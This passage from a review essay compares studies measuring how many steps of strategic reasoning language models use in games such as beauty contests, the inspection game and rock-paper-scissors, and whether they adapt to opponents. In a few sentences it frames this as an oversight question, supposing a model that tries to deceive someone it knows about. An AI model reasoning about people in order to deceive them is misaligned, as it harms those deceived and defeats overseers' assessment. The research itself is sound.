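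In the 11–20 game, human players averaged 3.14 steps of reasoning and no model exceeded 1.21, the reverse of the usual order. However, Kader and Lee counted requests of 15 or less as random, and a player following the equilibrium strategy requests 15 a quarter of the time. Some requests from a model trying to play that strategy would therefore be counted as random.

These estimates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The human estimate of 0.00 for the standard game comes from Nagel's students, but almost half of them guessed close to the level-1 or level-2 number. Claude 4 Sonnet's estimate of 4.00 has a confidence interval from 0.00 to 4.23. GPT-4 scores 2.39 here, against 0.25 under the plain prompt of Zhang and colleagues. The two studies used different targets, wording and statistical methods, so it would be a mistake to quote either figure as "GPT-4's level".

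### One level for all games, or one for each type

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) appears to provide direct evidence for stable levels. It had six models play 15 small two-player games against one another for 30 rounds each. Under the basic prompt, the models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13, and each model's level hardly changed with its opponent. Liu and colleagues concluded that a model's reasoning stays the same across opponents.

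But the basic prompt contained only the payoffs and the round number, so the models could not tell one opponent from another or adapt to them. When Liu and colleagues added a record of past rounds, the estimated level of all six models rose, from 0.66 to 1.46 for DeepSeek's chat model but only from 1.10 to 1.18 for GPT-4o. Letting a model first discuss the game with another copy of itself, acting as an adviser, lowered the estimated level of five of the six.

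*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses more varied games and reports large differences for the same model across games. The researchers estimated τ from 30 answers per game. The table shows the range of τ for four models over three competitive games, three cooperation games and three mixed-motive games, in which private and joint interests conflict.

| Model | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive |
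|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3.1–4.7 | 0.6–2.8 | 0.1–1.5 |
| o3-mini | 1.3–2.4 | 3.6–4.2 | 2.9–3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1–1.2 | 3.6–4.2 | 1.3–2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7–1.9 | 0.1–1.5 | 0.5–1.7 |

In competitive games, o1-preview appears to reason far more deeply than DeepSeek-R1, but the order reverses in cooperation games, so neither model has a single level for all games. These results fit Teo's version of the view fairly well, since Teo ties the level to the category of game. DeepSeek-R1's level stays low in all three competitive games and high in all three cooperation games, even though the payoffs change.

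However, τ doesn't measure the same thing in every game. The basic mixed-motive game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Defection is therefore the best response at level 1 and every level above, so the game can't distinguish between those levels. A model that usually cooperates, for whatever reason, gets a τ near zero, because the only player in the statistical model who doesn't favour defection is the random level-0 player. So o1-preview's τ of 0.14 in this game could mean that it reasoned shallowly or that it chose to cooperate.

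### Teo's experiments

To find out which features of a model set its level, Teo tested a single family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The tests included both base models, which continue a text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests. Teo also varied the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words), using five temperatures, two degrees of numerical compression, and neutral, cooperative or competitive wording, for a total of 360 combinations.

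In the two-thirds beauty contest, the guesses of each model size clustered at one or two points, while human guesses spread over several. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. Teo found that a higher temperature adds noise around the model's usual choice, rather than producing the mixture of levels expected if a model's level were only a matter of chance in sampling. Pooling different models and settings came closer to human variety. On Teo's measure of relative spread, a single specification scored 0.109, the pooled group 0.179 and people 0.200.

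This result supports the idea that copies of a model share a level. But it would also appear if the copies shared a belief about what other players will do, so on its own it can't show that the level is a limit on how deeply the model can reason.

Teo also argues that larger models have higher levels, but the evidence from the beauty contest is thin. At three of the five temperatures, the average guess falls as the models get larger, but only after Teo excludes the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. The remaining four sizes would fall in the expected order by chance one time in 24 (the reported p-value of 0.042). The 3-billion model's average guess was about 0.9 under heavy compression and about 44.5 under lighter compression, so its apparent depth depended on how heavily Teo had compressed it.

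The largest model in the study guessed 44.44, which converts to a depth of only 0.29 when measured from the usual starting point of 50. But 44.44 is also 100 multiplied twice by two-thirds, to two decimal places. The model may have started from 100 and taken two steps, or ruled out guesses above 66.7 and then those above 44.4. Its depth is therefore either close to level 0 or two steps, depending on the starting point.

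The claim that models are static comes from a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays each player 0.4 tokens, so it earns the group 1.6 tokens but costs the player who gave it 0.6. People typically start by giving about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

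Averaged over the other settings, the models' contributions rose slightly at every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of them 3-billion-parameter models with competitive wording, and the steepest decline was 0.63. Teo concludes that the models don't revise their beliefs about the other players during the game.

Teo tested retrieval by category by varying what the models knew about the length of the game. A selfish player has no reason to give anything in the last round, because nobody can respond afterwards. If everyone expects that, there is no reason to give in the second-last round either, and so on back to the start. This reasoning, called backward induction, doesn't work if the game has no known end, so cooperation is easier to sustain in that case.

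The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round than when it had ten fixed rounds. Smaller models and all the base models gave about the same in both versions. But when Teo announced the final round, the large model kept giving its usual amount at every temperature except one. People give somewhat less in a final round, and a purely selfish player gives nothing.

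According to Teo, the model has learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation, so it cooperates more when a game is described that way. A model that had worked out why the ending matters should also have reacted to the final round. This result is the most interesting in the study because it separates recognizing the kind of game from using one's position in it.

### Whether a cooperation game can show depth

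The final-round test has a possible flaw. The prompt in Teo's appendix describes a ten-round task, lists the results of two rounds, and then labels the current round as the final one. If Teo used this prompt as printed, the model had some reason to doubt that the round was final.

A larger problem is that the public goods game is a poor measure of a player's level. In a single round, giving nothing is the best response to anything the others might do, so selfish players at levels 1, 2 and 3 all give nothing. A model that gives ten tokens doesn't fit any of these levels. It may be playing without much thought, or it may favour outcomes good for the group.

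Teo measures the game's equivalent of depth differently, by how much more a model gives when the prompt states that the others are giving more. For the 32-billion model, each extra token from the others raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion model. The range for people who cooperate conditionally is 0.5 to 0.7. The larger model is therefore more responsive to the other players, but matching their generosity is reciprocity, and it isn't the response that earns most in that round.

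The same measurement weakens the case for calling the model static. A player who gives more when others give more has no reason to cut back unless somebody else does so first. Each of Teo's groups consisted of copies of one model with the same settings, so there may have been few free riders to react to. Human groups contain some, and they can drag everyone's contributions down. A model that responds to others could therefore keep its contributions flat because the others' contributions don't change. Placing the model among partners who steadily give less would be a better test.

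Cooperation also varies between models for reasons unrelated to depth. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In competitive games the models played similarly and close to the theoretical benchmarks, and in beauty contests they showed several steps of reasoning. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

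In Teo's own data, instruction tuning also had a large effect on cooperation, changing the models' opening contributions more than any other setting did. Model size had no clear effect on them. Since all the models came from one family, the similar contributions across sizes may reflect how Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 to treat other people.

The frontier models in Affonso's benchmark do stop cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end. Teo acknowledges this and suggests that backward induction appears in models larger than the ones in the study. That reading is sensible, but it considerably narrows the claim. If more capable models do use their position in a game, "static" describes small models from 2024, and we learn little from it about the systems that most need oversight.

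### Repeated guessing

Most of the other evidence for fixed levels comes from games that a model plays only once, so it can't show whether the model's level would change later. Repeated beauty contests are more informative. Kader and Lee had groups of 11 copies of each model play ten rounds, with the previous results in the prompt. With a target of two-thirds, every model's guesses fell towards zero, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped well short. With a target of four-thirds, where most models had scored zero in one-shot play, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 100. Lu also found that models converge on the equilibrium much as people do.

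These models clearly used the results of earlier rounds, so their falling guesses contradict Teo's claim that models don't update their beliefs during a game. The falling guesses don't show whether the models' depth changed, because guesses also fall when players take the same number of steps from each new average, as Nagel's students did.

### A limit or a belief

A guess of 18 in the two-thirds game is the best response to opponents who average 27. A model might guess 18 because it can't reason any further, or because it expects an average of 27. Alekseenko and colleagues favour the second explanation and conclude that most of the models overestimate their opponents. The best guess against Nagel's students was about 25, so the model's mistake against them was to reason too far.

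In one written answer, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lists the guesses for levels 0 to 3, predicts that most of its opponents will stop at the second or third level, and chooses 14 to undercut them. It could presumably have continued the chain. The written reasoning matches the choice, though such reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer.

The guesses also change with the description of the opponents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed 6.74 on average when told that its opponents had scored high on a test of careful thinking, and 41.94 when told that they had scored low. These guesses convert to depths of 4.9 and 0.4, a far wider range than a fixed level would allow.

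Alekseenko and colleagues had also told the model that it shared its opponents' skills and intelligence, so some of the change may come from the model playing a role. In one answer, Claude describes itself as someone with a low score who goes with a first instinct, and picks 35. The experiment can't separate this role-playing from the model's beliefs about its opponents. Either way, one sentence in the prompt changed the model's level.

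Llama 3.1 8B behaved much more like Teo's static player. Its averages for the same two groups were 38.46 and 41.06, and it guessed high in nearly every version of the game. Since Teo's models were also small or mid-sized, a fixed level may be a real feature of weaker models but not of stronger ones.

Experiments with newer models make a low fixed ceiling unlikely. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) redesigned the 11–20 game so that it could measure more steps of reasoning and the published solution no longer applied. Players ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than their opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and ten such steps lead from 70 to 50.

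Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's depth in the prompt and tested four models on this game and three others. The models generally took the right number of steps, up to the maximum of ten. Their errors usually came from miscounting the steps rather than miscalculating a reply. They did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from its past choices. Two of the four, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, are slightly smaller than Teo's largest model, so size alone can't set the limit.

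A model could still have a default level that it uses when the prompt gives no information about the other players. Most of the experiments described here are consistent with that, and the default may well differ between types of game. But a default would be much less useful to an overseer than a fixed level, because a model trying to deceive someone usually knows something about that person, and a short description of its opponents changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guesses substantially.

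## The view that models fit their depth to the opponent

In games like the 11–20 game, the best depth of reasoning is one step beyond the opponent's. A language model playing such a game might estimate how deeply its opponent reasons, go one step further if it can, and change its depth when it meets a different opponent. Teo's static players don't estimate the opponent's depth or adjust their own to it.

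If models adapt like this, an overseer needs more than one measurement of a model's level, because the level depends partly on the overseer. Economists were already arguing about whether people adapt this way before anyone tested language models.

### Weighing the cost of another step

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, propose that people behave as if they weighed the benefit of each further step of reasoning against its mental cost. Let c(k) be the cost of the k-th step to a particular player and v(k) its value, which depends only on the payoffs of the game. The player stops at the first k for which

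c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

Suppose a player's first four steps of reasoning take 1, 3, 6 and 10 units of effort, and each step is worth 4 units. The player takes two steps, because the third takes more effort than it is worth. If larger prizes raise the value of each step to 7, the same player takes three.

This stopping point limits the player's choice, but the choice also depends on what the player expects of the opponent. Changing the opponent can show whether a player is limited by its ability or by its expectations, because only a player that hasn't reached the limit of its ability can reason more deeply against an opponent who seems cleverer.

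Alaoui and Penta tested the theory on a modified 11–20 game. Players who chose the same number each received 10 extra tokens, and the bonus for undercutting by one was at least 20. The tie bonus makes 11 the best reply to 11, since requesting 11 earns 21 tokens and requesting 20 earns 20. The chain of best replies therefore ends at 11 instead of returning to 20.

Alaoui and Penta divided subjects into two groups, either by field of study or by test score, to change what they believed about their opponents. The labels gave subjects a reason to expect deeper reasoning from one group than from the other. In some treatments, a subject played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing someone in their own group, so the opponent's choice couldn't depend on what the opponent thought of the subject. Other treatments raised the bonus for undercutting.

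Subjects played at higher levels when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated. Beliefs about opponents made more difference when the incentive to reason was weaker. The effect of the bonus is harder to interpret than that of the opponent, because a larger bonus could lower requests even if players reasoned no further. A player who is unsure what the opponent will do has more reason to give up a token or two for a chance at a larger bonus.

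In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov et al. (2012) changed what undergraduates expected of their opponents in the two-thirds guessing game and found that the distribution of observed levels depended heavily on those expectations. Alekseenko and colleagues later used a similar manipulation on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describing its opponents as careful or careless thinkers.

### Whether people keep a level from game to game

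A person's level could also change from game to game for reasons unrelated to the opponent. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (2015), Georganas, Healy and Weber had 116 Ohio State University students play ten games without feedback. Six were two-person guessing games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment. The other four were new "undercutting" games, designed to make people think about their opponent's choice.

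In one undercutting game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the opponent by picking exactly one less than the opponent's number if the opponent picks 4 or lower, or by picking 4 if the opponent picks higher. A level-1 player, who expects a random choice, therefore picks 4. A level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and players at deeper levels pick 1.

The table shows how often a student had the same estimated level in two games, or in two sets of games, compared with how often this would happen if levels were random.

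| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games against all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Knowing a student's level in the undercutting games didn't help predict their level in the guessing games. Rankings didn't carry over either. If Ann reasoned more deeply than Bob in the undercutting games, Bob was slightly more likely than Ann to reason more deeply in the guessing games. Scores on tests of intelligence, memory and reading emotions from people's eyes mostly didn't predict levels.

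The students played each game against three opponents: a randomly chosen student, the student with the highest total score on the tests, and the student with the lowest. In the undercutting games, they played at higher levels against the highest scorer than against the lowest. In the guessing games, the opponent made no significant difference.

The guessing games may have measured depth badly. Only 14 per cent of guesses exactly matched any level's prediction, compared with 49 per cent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. Their subjects had longer instructions and had to pass a test on best replies before playing. Georganas and colleagues suggest that working through best replies is only one of several rules of thumb people have for playing games, and that only some games prompt them to use it.

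Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, found that people's depth of reasoning changed even between closely related games. It varied both within and between the five classes of games they used. Changes in incentives or in beliefs about opponents couldn't easily explain this, and neither could confusion or random error. These results are evidence against a fixed level, but they are also a problem for Alaoui and Penta's theory, which explains changes in depth by incentives, beliefs and the effort of thinking.

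Kader and Lee found that a model's level of reasoning varies a great deal between games, but so does a person's, often for no clear reason. To show that a model fits its depth to its opponent, an experimenter therefore has to keep the game the same and change only the opponent.

### A worker and an inspector

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which compared 2,099 model agents with 251 people. Mentalization means inferring what others believe and intend, and using this to choose one's own actions. Each agent was a separate run of DeepSeek's chat model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. The researchers ran the models between August and October 2025, so the results are for systems now more than a year old.

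In the first game, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses at the same time whether to inspect. The person or model always played the employee, for 150 rounds, against a program. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) used the same game and program in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, a study of people with brain injuries. They give the employee's points:

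| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 50 | 0 |
| Employee shirks | 0 | 50 |

An employee who tosses a coin every round earns half the maximum on average, a score of 0.5, whatever the employer does. To score above 0.5, the employee must therefore anticipate the employer with some success, and a score below 0.5 means that the employer is anticipating the employee.

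Sohail and colleagues describe the employer as reasoning at level 2 (k = 2). The program tracks how often the employee works and uses its own past choices to estimate what the employee expects it to do, then adds some randomness. It gives a weight of 0.3 to what the employee does and only 0.1 to what the employee expects, so its behaviour is closer to level 1 than the label suggests.

An employee can take advantage of the tracking. The program becomes less likely to inspect after the employee works and more likely to inspect after the employee shirks, so each choice makes the other more attractive next time. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat alternating between the two as a sign that a player anticipates the effect of its own choices. Among their 122 participants, those who alternated more earned more, with a correlation of 0.52.

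### Three explanations of the same choices

Sohail and colleagues fitted three learning models to the employees' choices. The simplest is reward learning, in which a player repeats whatever has paid well and ignores the employer. After each round, the player moves its estimate V of an action's value a fraction η (eta) of the way towards the reward R:

V ← V + η(R − V)

In the second model, which economists call fictitious play, the player tracks the opponent. The player keeps an estimate P of the probability that the employer won't inspect. If a is 1 when the employer didn't inspect and 0 when it did, the update is

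P ← P + η(a − P)

Working is then worth 50 − 100P points more than shirking, and a level-1 player chooses whichever is worth more. If P is 0.6, for example, working is worth 10 points less, so the player should shirk.

Influence play adds the effect of the player's own choice on the employer:

P ← P + η(a − P) + κ(w − Q)

Here w is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not, Q is the employee's estimate of the probability the employer gave to work, and κ (kappa) is the weight on this second kind of evidence. Working when the employer didn't expect it raises P, which makes shirking more attractive in the next round. This is level-2 play, and it reduces to tracking when κ is zero.

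The researchers also included a player who works with a fixed probability and learns nothing. They then compared how well each model predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to. The table shows the results, with payoffs as a share of the maximum. "Predicts first" marks agents that had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Employee | Payoff | Rounds worked | Rounds switched | Best-fitting model |
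|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, predicts first | 0.556 | 47% | 70% | Influence |
| Humans | 0.545 | 34% | 46% | Influence |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 34% | 53% | Influence |
| DeepSeek, predicts first | 0.502 | 40% | 39% | Tracking |
| Gemini, predicts first | 0.448 | 23% | 22% | Influence |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 5% | 4% | Reward learning |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 1% | 0.4% | Reward learning |
| Gemini | 0.284 | – | – | Constant rate |

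GPT-5's payoff did not differ significantly from the humans', and its choices fitted influence play without any special prompt. But neither GPT-5 nor the humans did much better than they would have by flipping a coin. They outscored DeepSeek mostly because DeepSeek played badly. It shirked in almost every round, and the employer responded by inspecting nearly two-thirds of the time.

The evidence for influence play is statistically much stronger for GPT-5 than for people. The influence model beat the constant-rate player by 1,153 points of predictive fit (standard error 40) for GPT-5 and by 60 points (standard error 26) for the humans. In Hsieh and colleagues' study, the three explanations were nearly tied, with average scores of 306.3 for influence play, 307.4 for reward learning and 308.4 for tracking (lower is better).

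The best-fitting model can still describe an agent poorly. Sohail and colleagues checked this by having each fitted model play the game and comparing its behaviour with that of the real agent. The reward-learning model fitted to DeepSeek chose to work in 66 per cent of simulated rounds, while the real DeepSeek did so in 1 per cent. "Reward learning" is therefore a misleading label for an agent that hardly ever changed its choice.

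The simulation of GPT-5 came close to its real payoff and amount of work, but switched in only 43 per cent of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53 per cent. Influence play is meant to explain switching, so GPT-5 was probably doing something that influence play leaves out.

### Asking for a prediction first

The prompt that asks for a prediction first is called Social Chain-of-Thought, and earlier researchers had used it to improve language models' play in repeated games. Sohail and colleagues didn't use it with GPT-5, which already reasons before answering.

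The prompt raised the payoffs of all three weaker models and changed which explanation fitted them best. The best fit changed from reward learning to tracking for DeepSeek, and from reward learning to influence play for GPT-4.1. Gemini had shown no sign of learning under the plain prompt, but influence play now fitted it best too. The new prompt asks for only one step of reasoning, a prediction followed by a reply. If GPT-4.1 and Gemini did reason at level 2, they added the second step themselves, and their behaviour under the plain prompt understates what they could do.

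The payoffs suggest a more modest interpretation for DeepSeek and Gemini, which gained by playing less predictably, a change that doesn't require understanding the employer. An employee who always plays the best reply to its own prediction earns points exactly when the prediction is right, so a payoff above 0.5 requires better-than-chance predictions. Only GPT-4.1 achieved this. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance. Gemini's were significantly worse than chance, so it would have earned more by choosing at random, even though its choices fitted the most sophisticated of the three learning models.

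The number of agents also makes the results look more general than they are. Agents running the same model with the same prompt behaved almost identically, and the researchers had set output randomness to its minimum for every model except GPT-5. Fifty DeepSeek agents are therefore closer to one player tested fifty times than to fifty people. Humans with a higher κ switched more and earned more, but Sohail and colleagues say they can interpret these relationships only for people, because the agents within each group differed so little.

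### Rock-paper-scissors against three depths

The inspection game had only one kind of opponent, so it couldn't show whether players change their depth. To test this, Sohail and colleagues had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2. A win scored 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. People played 40 rounds against each program, in varying order, while each model agent played 40 rounds against only one program. The researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z for the models, because language models tend to favour some of the usual names over others.

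The level-0 program tends to repeat the choices it has made most often. The level-1 program expects its opponent to do this and plays the counter, so it plays paper against someone who has mostly played rock. The level-2 program expects its opponent to counter the move it has played most. If it has mostly played rock, it expects paper and plays scissors. A player who works out that the best reply is rock is reasoning at level 3.

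GPT-5 scored higher than the humans and DeepSeek against every program, and it was the only player that did better as the opponent's depth increased. Its average score rose by 0.057 points a round for each extra level. The human score fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233. When DeepSeek had to predict its opponent's move first, its score fell by only 0.116 per level, but its overall average didn't change significantly.

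The prediction prompt moved DeepSeek up a level in the inspection game, but it seems to have held DeepSeek at a low level in rock-paper-scissors. With the plain prompt, the best description of DeepSeek's choices in rock-paper-scissors was a model that adjusts to its opponent. With the prediction prompt, the best description was tracking, which always stays at level 1.

GPT-5's lead over people may come partly from better access to the earlier rounds. Each model's prompt listed the previous ten rounds, and the model had no time limit, while the humans had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three seconds.

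On the other hand, the instructions gave people a good reason to think about their opponent by describing it as another person. This can affect how well people play. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had participants play repeated games against programs that modelled them. The participants beat the sophisticated programs when they thought they were playing against each other, but lost when they thought they were gambling in a casino.

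### Estimating depth round by round

A score doesn't show how deeply a player was reasoning in a given round. To estimate this, Sohail and colleagues used CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), a statistical model that Niklas Buergi and colleagues had tested on people. In CHASE, the player is unsure of the opponent's level and learns about it during the game.

In each round, CHASE uses the history of the game to predict how likely an opponent at each level is to make each move, then compares these predictions with the opponent's actual move. Suppose a player initially considers levels 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, and the opponent plays scissors. If a level-2 opponent would play scissors 60 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, the player's estimate of the probability that the opponent is at level 2 rises from a third to 60 per cent. The player then combines the predictions, weighting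 each level by its probability, and usually plays the best reply. A player who is fairly sure of facing a level-2 opponent is therefore playing at level 3.

The researchers fit CHASE to each player by choosing the five parameter values that best explain the player's moves. The parameters set how quickly the player updates its picture of past choices, how random its replies are, how strongly it responds to evidence about the opponent's level, how much it dislikes losing, and the greatest depth it can reach.

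By this measure, GPT-5 adapted to all three programs, playing one level above each of them more often than at any other level. Humans and DeepSeek did this clearly only against the level-0 program. Their results were mixed against the level-1 program, and they did not adapt to the level-2 program.

The researchers also examined players' estimated beliefs about their opponent's level at the end of each 40-round game, using only players whose greatest depth was estimated at level 3. These included 174 of the 188 GPT-5 participants but only 80 of the 184 people. Both GPT-5 and the people gave the correct level a probability above one third against every program. GPT-5's beliefs were more accurate, and the difference was largest against the deepest program.

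CHASE calculates these beliefs from the moves in the game and the five fitted numbers rather than observing them directly. If the fitted numbers imply that a player responds to evidence, the calculated belief will tend to move towards the opponent's true level, even if the player didn't choose its moves by estimating that level.

### How firmly the results show adaptation

In 45.4 per cent of rounds, CHASE did not give any level an estimated probability above one half. Sohail and colleagues excluded these rounds when they counted how often players were at the right depth. GPT-5's good record therefore covers only the rounds in which CHASE's estimates were fairly definite.

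CHASE was also not the best model of GPT-5. A rival called ToMk explained GPT-5's choices equally well with three adjustable numbers instead of five, so the formal comparison strongly favored it. This result is compatible with GPT-5 changing its depth, because in ToMk, confidence in different depths also rises or falls as the game goes on. Even so, the researchers used CHASE to describe GPT-5 because ToMk doesn't provide the same round-by-round estimates.

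Players who matched their opponent's depth more often scored only slightly higher, which is weak support for the idea that matching wins the game. The correlations were 0.12 for GPT-5, 0.16 for humans and 0.18 for DeepSeek, and none was statistically significant. When the researchers counted all rounds and used the most likely level, GPT-5's correlation was slightly negative. A correlation is hard to detect when agents behave similarly, which may explain the result for GPT-5 but not for humans.

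The participants in the GPT-5 analysis were also composites. Each agent had played only one program, so the researchers joined the games of three agents to make one participant with 120 rounds. This is a reasonable way to fit the model, because CHASE resets its beliefs for every new opponent and combining the agents in different ways made no significant difference to the estimates. But no GPT-5 agent ever moved from a shallow opponent to a deep one.

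Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with GPT-5 having one fixed level for each type of game. Copies of the same model, playing the same game with the same kind of prompt, beat programs at three different depths and did best against the deepest. Their play must have changed in some way with the opponent's moves. Alekseenko and colleagues could not show this, because they had told Claude what its opponents were like, while GPT-5 had only its opponent's past choices to go on. However, experiments with the newer GPT-5.4 suggest the opposite.

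Sohail and colleagues didn't vary the stakes, so their experiment can't show whether a model reasons more deeply when the stakes are higher, as Alaoui and Penta's theory implies people do. It also doesn't show whether an agent that has settled on one depth would notice if its opponent began to reason more deeply.

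## The view that these games do not measure depth

Teo infers a fixed depth of reasoning from a model's choices, and Sohail and colleagues infer a changing one. A sceptic doubts that these choices can reveal depth at all, because models may know the answers to famous games from their training text, and a single choice often fits several depths. A model's written reasoning might show which depth it used, but only if that reasoning actually produced the choice.

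### Games that models have read about

The beauty contest, the prisoner's dilemma and the 11–20 game appear with their solutions in decades of papers and textbooks. A model that has learned the solutions from those texts could give a level-2 answer without doing two steps of reasoning. Researchers can check for this by changing the game so that the published answer no longer helps.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that answered textbook games perfectly. They gave it unnamed tables of random payoffs, in which one player's gain was the other's loss, and asked for an equilibrium strategy for each player. They scored the answers by exploitability:

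E = max(Aq) − min(pA)

Here A is the table of the row player's payoffs, and p and q are the probabilities the model proposes for the row and column players. The first term is the most the row player could earn against q, and the second is the lowest payoff the column player could force on a row player using p. The two terms are equal only in equilibrium. Nie and colleagues divided E by twice the range of payoffs and counted anything below 0.10 as a success. In a game of matching coins, for example, the score is 0 if both players toss fairly, 0.10 if both favour heads 60–40, and 0.5 if both always show heads.

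The table gives success rates for tables of three sizes, counting the best of the model's four attempts at each game.

| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Every action equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| The action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

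The untrained model did far worse than a player who always picks the action with the best worst case. Giving it solved examples lowered its score further, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the model matching templates instead of calculating. This is good evidence that a perfect record on textbook games can come from recall.

A low score in these games is weaker evidence about depth. A level-2 player who replies perfectly to a level-1 opponent would fail many of them, because the best reply is usually a single action, while the equilibrium often requires randomizing between actions. The model also had to answer in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer only 8 per cent of the time, so Nie and colleagues don't treat its near-zero score as a test of its reasoning.

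Training also gave the small model a skill that looks like strategic calculation. Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding actions that a sensible player would rule out. The trained model solved 95 per cent of these, but only about 1 per cent of ordinary 12×12 games.

### Familiar games with new payoffs

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou et al., 2026) changed the payoffs, the labels or both in two well-known games. The models tested included several versions of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large.

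In one version of rock-paper-scissors, paper's win over rock was worth three points instead of one. Playing each move a third of the time is then a mistake, because an opponent who always plays paper gains two-thirds of a point per round on average. The equilibrium is to play scissors 60 per cent of the time, and rock and paper 20 per cent each. Many of the models still played each move about a third of the time, as we would expect if they were repeating the textbook answer. However, the reported settings capped each answer at 50 tokens (a few dozen words), which leaves little room to work out a new equilibrium.

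The other game was a prisoner's dilemma, which Georgousis and colleagues turned into a stag hunt by changing the payoffs so that cooperating became the best reply to a cooperator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with copies of themselves in every round of both versions. Georgousis and colleagues take the cooperation in the stag hunt as a sign that the models noticed the new incentives, but the models may just cooperate with copies whatever the payoffs.

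DeepSeek-R1 mostly defected in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Any short chain of reasoning would struggle to justify defecting in the stag hunt, because against an opponent who tosses a coin, cooperating earns 3.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. The defection there looks like a habit carried over from the prisoner's dilemma.

The effect of changing only the labels is unclear, because two of the published tables appear to be swapped. The relabelled dilemma keeps the original payoffs, under which sixteen rounds of mutual cooperation earn 64 points, but many scores in its table are 96. If the tables are swapped, the new labels made little difference to any model except Mistral Large, which scored lower.

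### New games and stronger models

Recall can't explain how well the best current models play. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates two-player card betting games. In one of them, players may peek at an opponent's card at the risk of paying a chip, and they lose three points for each King in their hand at the end. A model is very unlikely to have seen any of these games.

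Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 such games between April and September 2026. On the 27 games that the researchers could solve exactly, the frontier models did as well as an equilibrium player, while weaker models lost to the equilibrium strategy. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was wider on harder games, particularly those where an action's value depended on what happened later in the deal.

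Models may still have used general knowledge of poker, and Shadarevian and colleagues intended to measure that kind of transfer. However, they scored models in chips, and a good score doesn't show at what level a model reasons. They also found that reasoning about the opponent didn't yet improve results in single deals, so the best models may be winning by planning their own play carefully.

### One choice, several depths

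A new game can still be a poor measure of depth. In the coin game, for instance, a lie is consistent with every odd level, so it does not show which of those levels the player used. Zhang and Sarkar found a similar problem in a negotiation game that Zhang and colleagues had used in 2024 to study depth in language models.

Suppose two players divide three books, two hats and a ball. Each claims some of the items, and both get nothing if the claims overlap. A level-0 player claims two books and a hat. The best reply is to claim everything else, so a level-1 player claims one book, one hat and the ball. A level-2 player claims what the level-1 player leaves, which is two books and a hat. Levels 0 and 2 therefore make the same claim, whatever the level-0 player asks for, as long as both players value every item.

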